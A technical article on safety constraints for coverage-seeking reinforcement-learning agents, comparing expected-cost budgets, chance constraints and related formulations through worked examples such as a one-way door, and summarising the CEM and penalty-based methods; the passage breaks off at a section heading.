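# Safety constraints on coverage-seeking agents: expected cost, chance, CVaR and hard limits

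## Coverage-seeking agents, safety costs and the tail

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by acting and receiving a numerical reward, which normally measures progress on some task. A coverage-seeking agent has no task. Instead, it is rewarded for spreading its visits over many states of its environment, and the reward is highest in states it has seldom visited.

Some of those places are dangerous. *CEM* (Yang and Spaan, 2023) gives the example of an agent that controls a power network and causes a blackout by exploring without limits. Researchers usually respond by assigning a cost to unsafe behavior and capping the average cost. But the average can stay low even when a small share of runs ends in disaster. Other constraints address the bad runs more directly, and they differ considerably in what they still allow.

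### States, episodes and occupancy

The standard model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that nothing earlier affects those probabilities. An ordinary MDP also has a reward function, which work on coverage leaves out. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it assigns a probability to each action in each state. An episode is one run of the policy for a fixed number of steps T, after which the experimenter or simulator resets the environment to a starting state.

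Suppose the agent runs one policy for a very large number of episodes and someone records where it spends its time. The share of steps that fall in state s is the policy's occupancy of s:

p(s) = (1/T) × Σ Pr(s_t = s), summed over the T steps of an episode,

where s_t is the state at step t. Other versions exist. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, give later steps geometrically less weight. Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, object that such a discount sets an artificial time horizon, and they use the long-run shares of an agent that never stops. For safety work the fixed episode has a practical advantage, which Yang and Spaan point out: an electric vehicle has a battery of a certain size, and no discount applies to the charge it uses.

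State entropy condenses the occupancy into one number:

H = −Σ p(s) log p(s), summed over all states.

With natural logarithms, H is 0 when the agent spends all its time in one state, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of states, when the agent visits all of them equally. For an environment of three rooms, A, B and C, some values are:

| Share of time in A, B, C | State entropy |
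| --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.639 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.777 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 |

An agent that has never entered C gains a lot from spending a little time there. Moving 2 percent of its time to C closes about a fifth of the gap between its entropy of 0.693 and the maximum. *SEMDICE* (Lee, Sun and Abbeel, 2025) describes the usual training procedure, which gives the agent a reward of roughly −log p(s) for visiting state s. At occupancies of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, the reward is 0.71 for a step in A and 3.91 for a step in C.

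### Why anyone trains an agent without a task

Hazan and colleagues started this line of work by asking what an agent can usefully learn in an environment without a reward signal. They proposed looking for the policy whose occupancy is as even as possible, and gave an algorithm that provably comes close to it. The algorithm estimates the current occupancy, sets a reward that favors rarely visited states, trains a new policy on that reward, adds the policy to a growing mixture, and repeats.

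The practical reason to train an agent for coverage is to prepare it for later tasks. Lee and colleagues compare this to pretraining language and vision models on large amounts of unlabeled data, then adapting them to a specific task. If a later task gives a reward in only a few states, an agent that already visits every state will find them soon. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, add that such a policy may solve tasks that an agent starting from scratch cannot. Adamczyk and colleagues also mention data collection, in which the exploring agent gathers experience that other training runs use once someone has specified a reward.

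### Coverage across episodes and coverage within one

These methods nearly always maximize the entropy of the averaged occupancy rather than the average entropy of single episodes. This difference matters greatly for safety.

Mutti and colleagues give an example with two rooms and an agent that starts between them, with just enough steps to visit every state once. A policy that depends only on the current state does best by choosing either room with equal probability each time the agent is in the middle. Many episodes then cover one room twice and miss the other, while the rest cover both. Coverage is still perfectly even when averaged over infinitely many episodes. In general, the average entropy of single episodes cannot exceed the entropy of the averaged occupancy, because entropy is concave.

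In the three rooms, two policies can have the same state entropy but different average entropy within single episodes. A "steady" policy spends 2 percent of every episode in C and splits the rest evenly between A and B. A "mixed" policy splits its time evenly between A and B in 98 of every 100 episodes and spends the other two entirely in C. Both have occupancy 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, so both have a state entropy of 0.777. The average entropy of their single episodes is 0.777 for the steady policy and 0.679 for the mixed one. The algorithm of Hazan and colleagues returns a mixed policy of this kind, in which the agent draws one policy from a collection at the first step and follows it to the end.

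*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example in which the agent can cover every state only across multiple runs. The environment has a starting state and two end states that the agent can never leave. One action leads to either end state with equal probability. The other always leads to the same end state, but which one depends on an unknown fact about the environment. Every policy that maximizes state entropy takes the random action. With a discount factor of 0.9, the paper's formula gives an entropy of 0.949 for the random action and 0.325 for the certain one. The agent reaches only one end state in each run, yet the objective counts both as covered. Both end states are harmless in this example, but the entropies would be the same if one were harmful.

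### Episode cost and its distribution

A cost is a nonnegative number that the designer attaches to an unsafe state or action. The episode cost is the sum of these numbers over one episode. Safety-Gymnasium is a public suite of simulated robot tasks. Its navigation tasks add a cost for each safety violation at each step, and its locomotion tasks add a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*). The starting state, the agent's choices and the environment's responses all involve chance, so the episode cost has a distribution even when the policy is fixed. The tail of this distribution consists of the rare episodes with the highest cost.

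Tetteh and Fleming describe a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, the same as that of a policy that incurs a cost of 10 every time and so has no tail. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) also criticize expected cost for giving rare severe events and frequent mild ones the same score. The two policies are equally bad if the cost stands for fuel or wear, which adds up from one episode to the next, but not if 10 stands for a scratch and 100 for a collision with a person.

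For a coverage-seeking agent the coincidence of means has a structural cause. Suppose every step in room C costs 1, A and B are free, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. The steady policy and the mixed policy then compare as follows:

| | Steady policy | Mixed policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State entropy | 0.777 | 0.777 |
| Mean episode cost | 20 | 20 |
| Average cost of the worst 10 percent of episodes | 20 | 200 |
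| Highest episode cost | 20 | 1,000 |

The mean cost is T times the sum of p(s) × c(s), where c(s) is the cost of a step in s, so it depends on the policy only through the occupancy. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, use the same fact to write a cumulative-cost limit as a condition on the occupancy. Two policies with the same occupancy therefore have the same objective value and mean cost, even if their worst episodes differ.

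### States with no way back

An agent can fail by incurring a high safety cost during an episode or by entering a state from which it cannot return, and either can happen without the other. For example, a robot can run up a large cost by crossing a hazard repeatedly and still be able to drive home. It can also lose the ability to return after a single low-cost step.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) frames the problem in terms of ergodicity, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. In an ergodic environment, the agent can eventually undo every mistake, so it can reasonably explore by simply favoring states it has rarely visited. Most physical systems are not ergodic. A crashed model helicopter cannot recover on its own, and a skier who descends into a valley without a lift is stuck there. Some theoretical work on coverage still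 assumes ergodicity. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that their method converges when every state is reachable from every other, and in their grid worlds the absorbing cells send the agent back to the start.

An absorbing state is one that no action leads out of. More often, an agent past the point of no return is confined to a region of states rather than a single one. *TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) defines a trap state as one from which every action leads to a trap state, either the same one or another. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, a robotics benchmark from Apple, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) ask whether any sequence of permitted actions can return the system to its starting conditions. Their examples include an object pushed off a table and out of the arm's reach, a burnt-out motor, and spilled grains that a robot cannot gather up.

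The designer of the cost function decides whether it penalizes such an event. The function may add a cost at every step after the event, so that the total depends on how much of the episode remains. It may add a cost only once, at entry, in which case permanent failure can add no more to the total than brushing against an obstacle. It may also add no cost at all. Li and colleagues note that trap states typically carry no label and no negative reward. If the function only penalizes speeding, a machine lying broken on the floor incurs no cost and counts as safe.

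Resets make the risk even harder to judge. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling into a trap at each step, its chance of falling in during an episode of 1,000 steps is about 9.5 percent, and the simulator then restores it. Shaik and Venkataraman show that without resets, the probability of having fallen in rises toward one if the per-step risk stays above some positive level. An average over resettable episodes therefore counts a permanent failure as lasting no longer than the rest of one episode, which may be fair for a simulated robot but greatly understates the harm for a real one.

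### The families of constraint

In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. The agent maximizes one quantity while a constraint keeps another within a limit. When the limit applies to cost, the literature calls it the budget. There are five main families of constraints.

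- An expected-cost budget limits the average episode cost.
- A chance constraint limits the probability that a bad event happens at any point during an episode.
- A CVaR constraint (conditional value at risk) limits the average cost of the worst fraction alpha of episodes.
- An almost-sure budget requires the episode cost to stay within the limit with probability one.
- A state-wise constraint sets a limit for every single step, for example that the agent never enter a given set of states.

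Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort seven common formulations into two classes. Four use expectations and describe safety on average. The other three use probabilities and require a limit to hold almost surely, either on the total cost of an episode or on the cost of each step. The researchers expect the almost-sure class to be safer but usually earn less reward.

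Two placements in this scheme can mislead a newcomer. The chance constraint is among the expectations although it limits a probability. This is reasonable because the probability of an event is the expected value of a variable that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. The formulation that the survey calls "state constraint" limits the expected number of visits to unsafe states, with later visits discounted, so it also permits some visits if they are rare enough. CVaR, which is an average over the tail alone, is not among the seven formulations.

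Most work on coverage constrains expected cost. Yang and Spaan call a policy safe if its expected cost over the episode stays within the threshold, and they maximize state entropy under that constraint.

### A one-way door

We can use a small example to work out what each family permits. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the budget is 25, as in all of Tetteh and Fleming's tasks. The agent starts in an area where it can move freely at no cost. A one-way door leads to a second area, where every step costs 1. The agent can reach the states in the second area only through this door, and it cannot return once inside.

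The agent goes through the door only if it chooses to, and it can do so at any step. If it goes through with k steps left, it spends all k on the far side, and the episode's cost is k. Its objective is the state entropy over both areas together, so an agent that always stays on the near side leaves part of the environment uncovered.

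## Expected-cost budgets: what an average allows

The usual way to restrain the agent at the one-way door is to cap its average episode cost. A Markov decision process with a cost function and a cap of this kind is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. The condition is

E[C] ≤ d,

where C is the cost of an episode, d is the budget and E is the average over all the episodes that the policy can produce. In the example, d is 25.

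The mean cost is T times the sum of p(s) × c(s), so it is linear in the occupancy. Each extra percent of time in an unsafe state adds the same amount, however much time the agent already spends there. This linearity makes it easier to maximize entropy within the budget. If the agent may draw one of several policies at the start of each episode, any weighted average of two achievable occupancies is also achievable, so the achievable occupancies form a convex set. A linear budget cuts this set along a flat plane, and the remaining piece is still convex. Entropy is concave, so on that piece an optimizer can't get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one. In practice the agent adjusts the parameters of a neural network, and the problem is not convex in those parameters. Wolf and colleagues still use the underlying convex structure, which they call hidden convexity, to prove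 that their method works.

Linearity also lets an agent stay within budget while sometimes following a reckless policy. Suppose a harmless policy never incurs a cost and a reckless one has an expected cost of 1,000 per episode. An agent that follows the reckless policy in 2.5 percent of its episodes and the harmless one in the rest has an expected cost of 25 per episode, which meets a budget of 25. As long as a harmless policy exists, the budget permits any other policy if the agent uses it rarely enough.

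### How the multiplier enforces the budget

Most algorithms for CMDPs fold the budget into the objective. The agent maximizes

H − ω × (E[C] − d),

where ω is a nonnegative number called the Lagrange multiplier, or safety weight. It acts as a price on cost, and the algorithm finds the right price by trial and error:

1. It runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and averages their costs.
2. It subtracts the budget from this average.
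3. It multiplies the difference by a small learning rate η and adds the result to the multiplier: ω ← max(0, ω + η × (average cost − d)).
4. It changes the policy so as to increase entropy minus ω times the expected cost, then starts again with a new batch.

If the agent's mean cost exceeds the budget, the penalty weight on cost rises and the next policy is more careful. If the mean cost is below the budget, the weight falls, possibly to zero. The process can settle only where the mean cost equals the budget, or where it is below the budget and the weight is zero. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses the same update rule for agents with a task, but its entropy measures how random the agent's actions are rather than how widely it travels.

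In the three-room example, a step in C earned the agent 3.91 and a step in A earned 0.71, at occupancies of 0.02 and 0.49. A penalty of 3.20 on each step in C removes the difference. If the agent can divide its time freely, it then has no reason to visit C more or less often. But the penalty is the same for every step in C, whether it is the only one in its episode or the thousandth, so the objective does not discourage the agent from concentrating its unsafe steps in a few episodes.

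The update of ω has the same limitation. If every episode in a batch of 20 costs 25, the average cost is 25. The average is also 25 if 19 episodes cost nothing and one costs 500, so ω stays unchanged in both cases.

Sampling also makes the multiplier ω fluctuate. Suppose the agent takes the reckless policy in 2.5 percent of its episodes and each such episode costs 1,000. About 60 percent of batches of 20 then contain no reckless episode, and each of these lowers ω by 25η. Another 31 percent contain exactly one, which brings the batch average to 50 and raises ω by 25η. The remaining 9 percent contain two or more and raise it by more. As long as ω stays above zero, the rises and falls cancel on average, so the multiplier puts no lasting pressure on the agent to stop.

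### What the average guarantees about the tail

A cap on the mean does limit the tail to some extent. Since costs are never negative, an episode that costs at least k contributes at least k to the average, and every other episode contributes at least zero. So E[C] ≥ k × Pr(C ≥ k), and with the budget in force

Pr(C ≥ k) ≤ d/k.

This is Markov's inequality. For a budget of 25 it gives:

| Episode cost of at least | Highest possible share of episodes |
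| --- | --- |
| 25 | 100% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 100 | 25% |
| 250 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% |

No better bound follows from the mean alone. For any k above the budget, a policy whose episodes cost exactly k with probability d/k, and nothing otherwise, has mean d and reaches the bound. A policy cannot reach the bound at every k. If 2.5 percent of episodes cost 1,000 and the rest cost nothing, then only 2.5 percent cost 50 or more, although the bound allows 50 percent. But the designer does not choose which of these distributions the agent ends up with.

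The inequality is weakest near the budget. With a budget of 25, up to 96 percent of episodes can cost 26 if the rest cost nothing, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still exceed the budget in nearly every episode.

### The one-way door under a budget of 25

The agent can reach the extreme case of Markov's inequality at the one-way door. Entering at the first step costs 1,000, forty times the budget, so a policy can do so in 2.5 percent of episodes, or one in 40, and still count as safe.

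Entering later incurs less cost, so the agent can enter more often. If it always enters with k steps left, the budget allows it to do so in a fraction 25/k of its episodes. That is 5 percent with 500 steps left and 25 percent with 100. With 25 steps left, the agent can enter in every episode. Each episode then has a cost of exactly 25, so the cost distribution has no tail and no episode exceeds the budget, but every episode ends in an area that the agent cannot leave.

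These policies require the agent to keep track of time. A simpler policy goes through the door with the same small probability at every step the agent spends on the near side. If that probability is about 1 in 20,000, the mean cost is 25. The agent then goes through the door in about 5 percent of episodes, almost equally likely at any step, and those episodes have an average cost of about 504.

In all of these cases, an agent that uses its whole budget spends 2.5 percent of its total time on the far side. The constraint limits only that share, so the agent may enter in anywhere from one episode in 40 to every episode.

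### Discounting and late harm

Many versions of the constraint multiply the cost at step t by γ^t before summing, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later costs count for less. The expected-cost formulation in the survey by Wachi and colleagues has this form, and so does the safety constraint of Wolf and colleagues.

To compare the two sums, the budget needs converting. Yang and Spaan divide it by T × (1 − γ), which is exact, for long episodes, when the expected cost is the same at every step. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the budget of 25 becomes 2.5. At the one-way door the two budgets then permit very different things:

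| Step of entry | Plain cost | Highest share of episodes, plain budget | Discounted cost | Highest share of episodes, discounted budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 2.5% | 100 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 900 | 2.8% | 36.6 | 6.8% |
| 500 | 500 | 5% | 0.65 | 100% |
| 900 | 100 | 25% | 0.007 | 100% |

The two budgets agree when the agent enters at the first step. When it enters at about step 370 or later, the discounted budget lets it go through the door in every episode. An agent that enters at step 370 then spends about 630 steps on the far side each time, about 25 times what the plain budget allows on average. Discounting may still make sense where later harm matters less, or where an episode could end at any moment. It is a poor fit for an agent that takes a long time to find the door, as an agent trained for coverage may well do.

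### An average-cost budget in practice: CEM

Yang and Spaan built their algorithm, Constrained Entropy Maximization (CEM), around the plain, undiscounted sum.

In an environment with continuous states, the agent almost never visits the same state twice, so counting visits is useless. CEM instead measures the distance from each visited state to its k-th nearest neighbor among the other visited states. Large distances mean that the visits are spread thinly over a wide area, and the algorithm uses the distances to estimate entropy. It reweights samples from the current policy to estimate the entropy of a slightly changed policy, and it limits how far the distribution of states may move in one round. The safety weight follows the update rule above, using the average undiscounted cost of the latest batch.

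CEM still uses discounted costs to update the policy, because the plain sum over a long episode varies so much that training on it tends to be unstable. It uses undiscounted costs for the weight. The paper argues that the two are nearly proportional if the episode is much longer than 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps at the γ of 0.99 used in the experiments. The experiments' episodes last between 300 and 1,200 steps, so some are arguably not much longer than that. The argument also assumes that the expected cost per step is constant throughout the episode. This assumption fails at a one-way door, because the share of episodes that have already gone through can only grow. The weight would still register the late costs, but the policy update would understate them. With γ = 0.99, a cost 69 steps after an action has half the influence of an immediate one.

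The experiments covered five environments, three of them fairly simple and two from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks. An unsafe step costs 1 and any other step costs 0. The settings come from Yang's doctoral thesis, *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which describes CEM at greater length. The last column applies Markov's inequality to those settings, so its values are upper bounds, not measurements.

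| Environment | What is unsafe | Steps per episode | Budget | Highest share of episodes that could be unsafe at every step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BasicNav | A hazard in the middle of a flat map | 1,200 | 10 | 0.8% |
| MountainCar | Going too far left | 400 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| CartPole | Leaving a permitted region | 300 | 5 | 1.7% |
| PointGoal | Several hazards and a vase | 500 | 25 | 5% |
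| CarButton | A wrong button, moving obstacles and fixed hazards | 500 | 25 | 5% |

Yang and Spaan compared CEM with three other methods, running each with ten random seeds. MEPOL maximizes state entropy and ignores safety. SAC-λ-RF keeps to a cost budget but maximizes only the randomness of the agent's actions. SAC-λ-IR adds a bonus for being far from previously visited states. MEPOL explored widely in every environment but exceeded the budget. Heat maps from the simpler environments show that it covered the dangerous areas as well as the safe ones. Both SAC-λ versions became safe and improved their coverage in MountainCar and CartPole, but they did not explore well in the other three environments. Only CEM explored widely while keeping its average cost within the budget.

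The researchers then used the trained policies as guides for agents learning a task in PointGoal and CarButton. With CEM as the guide, the new agent earned high rewards quickly and stayed safe during training. With MEPOL, it also earned rewards quickly but was not noticeably safer than an agent learning from scratch. SAC-λ-RF was a very safe guide, but the agent it guided ended up performing worse than the one learning from scratch.

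This is good evidence that an average-cost budget and a coverage objective can work together. It isn't evidence about the tail of the cost distribution, because the paper reports only average costs. The shaded bands in its graphs show the spread between the ten training runs, each averaged over its episodes, so they don't show how much individual episodes varied.

Yang also tested how sensitive CEM is to its settings in BasicNav. Longer episodes made it harder for the agent to be safe, while changing γ from 0.1 to 0.99 made little difference. But the agent can pass through BasicNav's hazard and leave, so most of the cost of entering it arrives at once. Discounting should matter much more where one step leads to a long series of costs.

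### A guarantee for the final policy

CEM has only an approximate convergence result, and Wolf and colleagues class it as a heuristic method. They were also dissatisfied with an earlier multiplier method by Ying and colleagues, whose proof concerns the average over all the policies the algorithm passes through during training. In that average, a policy that exceeds the budget can cancel out one that stays under it, so the last policy, which is the one somebody would use, may be over budget.

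Their own method, Policy Gradient Penalty, has no multiplier. It adds a penalty proportional to the square of the overspend:

β × (max(0, mean cost − budget))²,

where β is a fixed number that the designer chooses. In each round, the algorithm runs a batch of episodes, estimates the occupancy, and works out how a little more time in each state would change the entropy and the penalty. It treats these two quantities as rewards and takes an ordinary training step. Below the budget, the penalty and its slope are both zero, so the agent pays nothing for cost. Above the budget, the price per unit of cost grows in proportion to the overspend.

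The main theorem shows that, for any tolerance ε and with suitable settings, the final policy's expected entropy is within ε of the best the constraint allows, and its expected cost exceeds the budget by at most ε. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, a well-behaved link between the policy's parameters and its occupancy, and strong duality, meaning that some finite multiplier would reproduce the constrained optimum. The required number of episodes grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 64. The researchers consider this pessimistic, and their experiments worked with much smaller batches than the theory requires.

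The first experiment uses a grid of tiles with four holes in the middle. Over the last 1,000 rounds of training and ten seeds, 92.4 percent of the new method's saved policies had a constraint value within 0.01 of the limit, compared with 51.0 percent for the method of Ying and colleagues, which kept swinging from one side of the limit to the other. In the second experiment, a cart must swing up a pole without leaving a stretch of track. Over five seeds, 94.5 percent of the new method's saved policies were within 0.01 of the limit, compared with 53.3 percent for the older method, and 86.1 percent kept the pole up for more than 60 steps, compared with 41.6 percent. In the grid, once β was large enough to enforce the constraint, its value hardly affected the final entropy. A larger β mainly slowed training, which took 2,200 rounds with β at 0.005 and 10,000 with β at 100.

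The theorem rules out cancellation between policies, but not between episodes. Its overspend, max(0, E[C] − d), compares the budget with the average cost, so low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones. Averaging each episode's excess instead gives E[max(0, C − d)]. For an agent that goes through the one-way door at the start in 2.5 percent of episodes, the first measure is 0 and the second is 24.4. The percentages from the experiments are likewise shares of policies whose average cost was acceptable, not shares of episodes without an accident.

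In the grid experiment, a step in a hole costs 50, a step on any other tile costs −0.001, and the mean cost must not exceed zero. Steps on safe tiles therefore offset steps in holes, and at most about 1 in 50,000 steps, weighted by discounting, can be in a hole. This limit is strict, but it applies only to the average, so the agent could spread those steps thinly or take many of them in one very bad episode.

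### Why designers still use the average

The strongest argument for expected cost is that it works with almost every existing algorithm. Wachi and colleagues say it is popular because it has the same structure as expected reward. If both use the same discount factor, the value of reward plus λ times cost equals the value of the reward plus λ times the value of the cost. A method that can maximize a sum of rewards can therefore also handle the cost, and theorists have proved results about optimality and safety. Joint chance constraints are much harder to solve directly, so most work on them relies on approximations or extra assumptions.

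Costs of this kind are also easy to combine. Ray and colleagues describe CMDPs with several cost functions, each with its own limit. They argue that a rule such as not striking a human should carry over from one task to the next, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another. This matters especially for an agent trained for coverage, since nobody yet knows what its task will be. They also object to using a fixed penalty in the reward instead, because a designer cannot tell in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. The agent is unsafe if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. With a budget, the designer states the level directly and the algorithm searches for the penalty that achieves it.

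These are good reasons to separate safety from reward and write it as a constraint, but weaker reasons to constrain the mean. Ray and colleagues mention chance and CVaR constraints as possible extensions of the framework, and much of their argument would support those equally well. The remaining reasons to use the mean are convenience and the cases, such as fuel, in which only the total matters.

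Shrinking the budget makes disasters rarer but no less severe. If one disaster in 40 episodes is too many, the designer can cut the budget from 25 to 0.1, which by Markov's inequality limits entry at the first step to one episode in 10,000. Those episodes still cost 1,000 each. Yang also objects that worst-case costs can stay large even under an extremely small threshold, and adds that it is hard to know how far to shrink it. A smaller budget restricts harmless contact too. With a budget of 0.1, the agent may touch a mild hazard for only one step in every ten episodes, so it may have to leave large parts of the environment unexplored.

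At a budget of exactly zero, the average becomes a hard limit, because nonnegative costs can average zero only if they are zero with probability one. The multiplier method can approach this limit but not reach it. The entropy reward for a state, −log p(s), grows without limit as the agent visits it less often, so no finite multiplier keeps an entropy-maximizing agent away from a state altogether.

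The other option is to keep the budget and raise the cost assigned to catastrophes. Multiplying every cost by the same factor is equivalent to dividing the budget by that factor. It is better to raise the cost of only the worst events, which leaves the cost of mild ones unchanged. But the designer then has to know which events are the worst, and an agent that seeks out unfamiliar states is likely to find some that nobody labeled.

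The algorithm also can't respond to a catastrophe until one occurs in training. To hold disasters to one episode in 10,000 with a budget of 25, the designer must set their cost at 250,000. CEM's longest training runs had 500 batches of 20 episodes, or 10,000 episodes. An agent that caused disasters at exactly the permitted rate would have a 37 percent chance of finishing such a run without causing one. If it incurred no other costs, its safety weight would never rise, and it would train as if there were no constraint. When a disaster did occur, the average cost for that batch would jump to at least 12,500, and the weight would rise sharply and take hundreds of disaster-free batches to come down again. Any method that learns only from sampled episodes has trouble with events this rare, but a very high cost makes the signal especially erratic.

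The higher cost can also turn the budget into a limit on how often the agent goes through the door. If the designer applies this cost once, when the agent enters, and puts no other costs under the same budget, the expected cost is the cost of entry times the probability of entry.

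## Chance constraints: how often, but not how badly

A designer can also use a chance constraint, which directly limits the probability of going through the door. The term covers two conditions, and policies that satisfy one can violate the other.

An entry limit caps the probability that the agent is in an unsafe set U at any point in the episode:

Pr(s_t is in U for at least one step t) ≤ δ.

A cost-threshold limit caps the probability that the episode cost exceeds a number d:

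Pr(C > d) ≤ δ.

These are the same condition if d is zero and only unsafe steps have a cost. They differ in the three-room example. The steady policy enters room C in every episode, at a cost of 20 each time, while the mixed policy enters it in two episodes out of 100, at a cost of 1,000. A 5 percent entry limit therefore allows the mixed policy and forbids the steady one, while a 1 percent limit on costs above 25 allows the steady policy and forbids the mixed one.

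Both conditions limit how often bad episodes occur, regardless of how bad they are. If each step in C cost a thousand times as much, the mixed policy would still enter C in 2 percent of episodes.

The bad event can depend on a sequence of states. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose average speed over some period exceeds a limit. This can't be determined from a single state, so the paper's method labels whole trajectories, or parts of them, as safe or unsafe.

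### A limit for the episode or for each step

Control theorists distinguish a joint chance constraint, which limits the probability of any unsafe step in the whole episode, from a stage-wise one, which limits the probability at each step separately. If each step independently has a 0.1 percent chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe step in 1,000 is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. To keep that chance to 1 percent, the designer would need a per-step limit of about 0.001 percent.

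Steps are rarely independent, so the per-step probability of being unsafe doesn't determine how many episodes fail. With 1,000-step episodes, if one episode in 1,000 is unsafe throughout and the others are safe, the per-step probability and the share of failed episodes are both 0.1 percent. If every episode has exactly one unsafe step, at a random time, the per-step probability is still 0.1 percent, but every episode fails.

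An agent that has gone through the one-way door is still on the far side at the last step. A 1 percent limit on the chance of being there at each step is therefore the same as a 1 percent limit on the chance of ever going through. But a 0.1 percent risk of going through at each step still adds up to a 63 percent risk of ever going through.

Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, explain that stage-wise limits are popular for systems that run forever because, under mild assumptions, such systems are certain to leave the safe set eventually. They argue that a limit on the whole trajectory is usually more meaningful for episodes of fixed length. But that limit applies to each episode separately, so failures still accumulate over many episodes.

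### A flag for past failure

A robot that has crossed a hazard may now be in a safe state, but its episode has already failed. Planning methods that work step by step can't account for that failure unless the state records it. Schmid and colleagues therefore add a flag to the state. The flag starts at 1 if the starting state is safe, drops to 0 the first time the agent is in an unsafe state, and stays at 0. Its average value at the end of the episode is the probability that the whole episode was safe. This is a simple case of state augmentation, which adds a record of the past to the state. The one-way door needs no flag, because the agent's position already shows whether it has gone through.

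The flag also lets the designer charge a cost of 1 when it drops and nothing afterwards. The episode cost is then 1 if the episode failed and 0 if it didn't, so

E[C] = Pr(failure).

If an episode incurs a cost of 1 when the agent first enters an unsafe state and no further cost after that, only the number of bad episodes matters, and a 1 percent limit on entry is equivalent to an expected-cost budget of 0.01. The difference between expected-cost and chance constraints therefore depends partly on how the designer defines the cost. If every unsafe step adds to the cost, the agent can stay within the same budget by having more bad episodes that are shorter, or fewer that are longer.

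Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that limits on cumulative cost and limits on probability are not equivalent. This is true when the cost depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, but not once the state includes the flag. The useful geometry of the expected-cost problem then carries over. The failure probability is linear in the occupancy of the enlarged state space, and state entropy is still concave in it, because the time spent in a place is the sum of the time spent there with the flag at 1 and with the flag at 0.

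The equivalence requires an undiscounted sum, since discounting would again favor late entry. With γ = 0.99, an agent that waited until step 459 could go through the door in every episode and stay within a budget of 0.01. Small batches are also a problem here, because at a true failure rate of 1 percent, about 82 percent of batches of 20 episodes contain no failure.

### Counting unsafe steps instead

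Many methods avoid the flag by limiting the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues reproduce the justification from a 2015 paper by Ono and colleagues on planning for space exploration. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities:

Pr(at least one unsafe step) ≤ Σ Pr(s_t is in U) = E[number of unsafe steps].

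If the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode is at most 0.01, the failure probability is at most 1 percent. The expected number equals the failure probability times the average number of unsafe steps in a failed episode, so using it as a bound overstates the failure probability by a factor of that average.

The factor can reach 1,000 at the one-way door. An agent that enters at the first step could enter in only one episode in 100,000, although the designer meant to allow one in 100. The bound is exact if the agent enters with one step left.

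Schmid and colleagues show that counting unsafe steps can reverse the ranking of two policies by probability of failure. In their three-step example, one policy fails at the first step with probability 10 percent and stays unsafe, while the other fails only at the last step, with probability 20 percent. The expected numbers of unsafe steps are 0.3 and 0.2, so a planner that minimizes this number selects the second policy, even though it is twice as likely to fail.

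They also measured the loss on a simulated vehicle that tries to stay near the center of a map, where the center is unsafe. Its score is a sum of squared distances, so lower is better. With a required safety of 60 percent, the exact method scored 4,122 and the step-counting method 5,822. At 10 percent, the scores were 1,522 and 4,113. When they computed the step-counting plan's safety exactly instead of using Boole's bound, its score at 10 percent improved to 3,330, so the bound accounts for part of that gap.

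The cruder method, step counting, has one advantage: it penalizes long failures. In another test, both methods kept the vehicle safe in 90 percent of runs. With step counting, a vehicle that strayed into the restricted area tended to leave as fast as possible. With the exact method, it carried on through, because staying longer brought no further penalty once the flag had dropped. The same happened in a model of a fishery, where the stock had to stay above a critical level for 100 steps with probability 75 percent. The exact method's policy caught more fish, 130.1 units against 121.7, partly by taking whatever was left once the stock was in serious danger. The step-counting policy deliberately fished the stock to collapse, but only near the end. Schmid and colleagues conclude that the exact formulation suits systems that reset after every episode and in which a constraint no longer matters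 once broken.

A similar shortcut works for cost-threshold limits. By Markov's inequality, a policy with a mean cost of at most 0.25 has at most a 1 percent chance of a cost above 25. Khonji (2023), in *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs*, warns that this approximation meets the limit but can give results arbitrarily worse than the optimum.

### Drawing lots between a safe plan and a risky one

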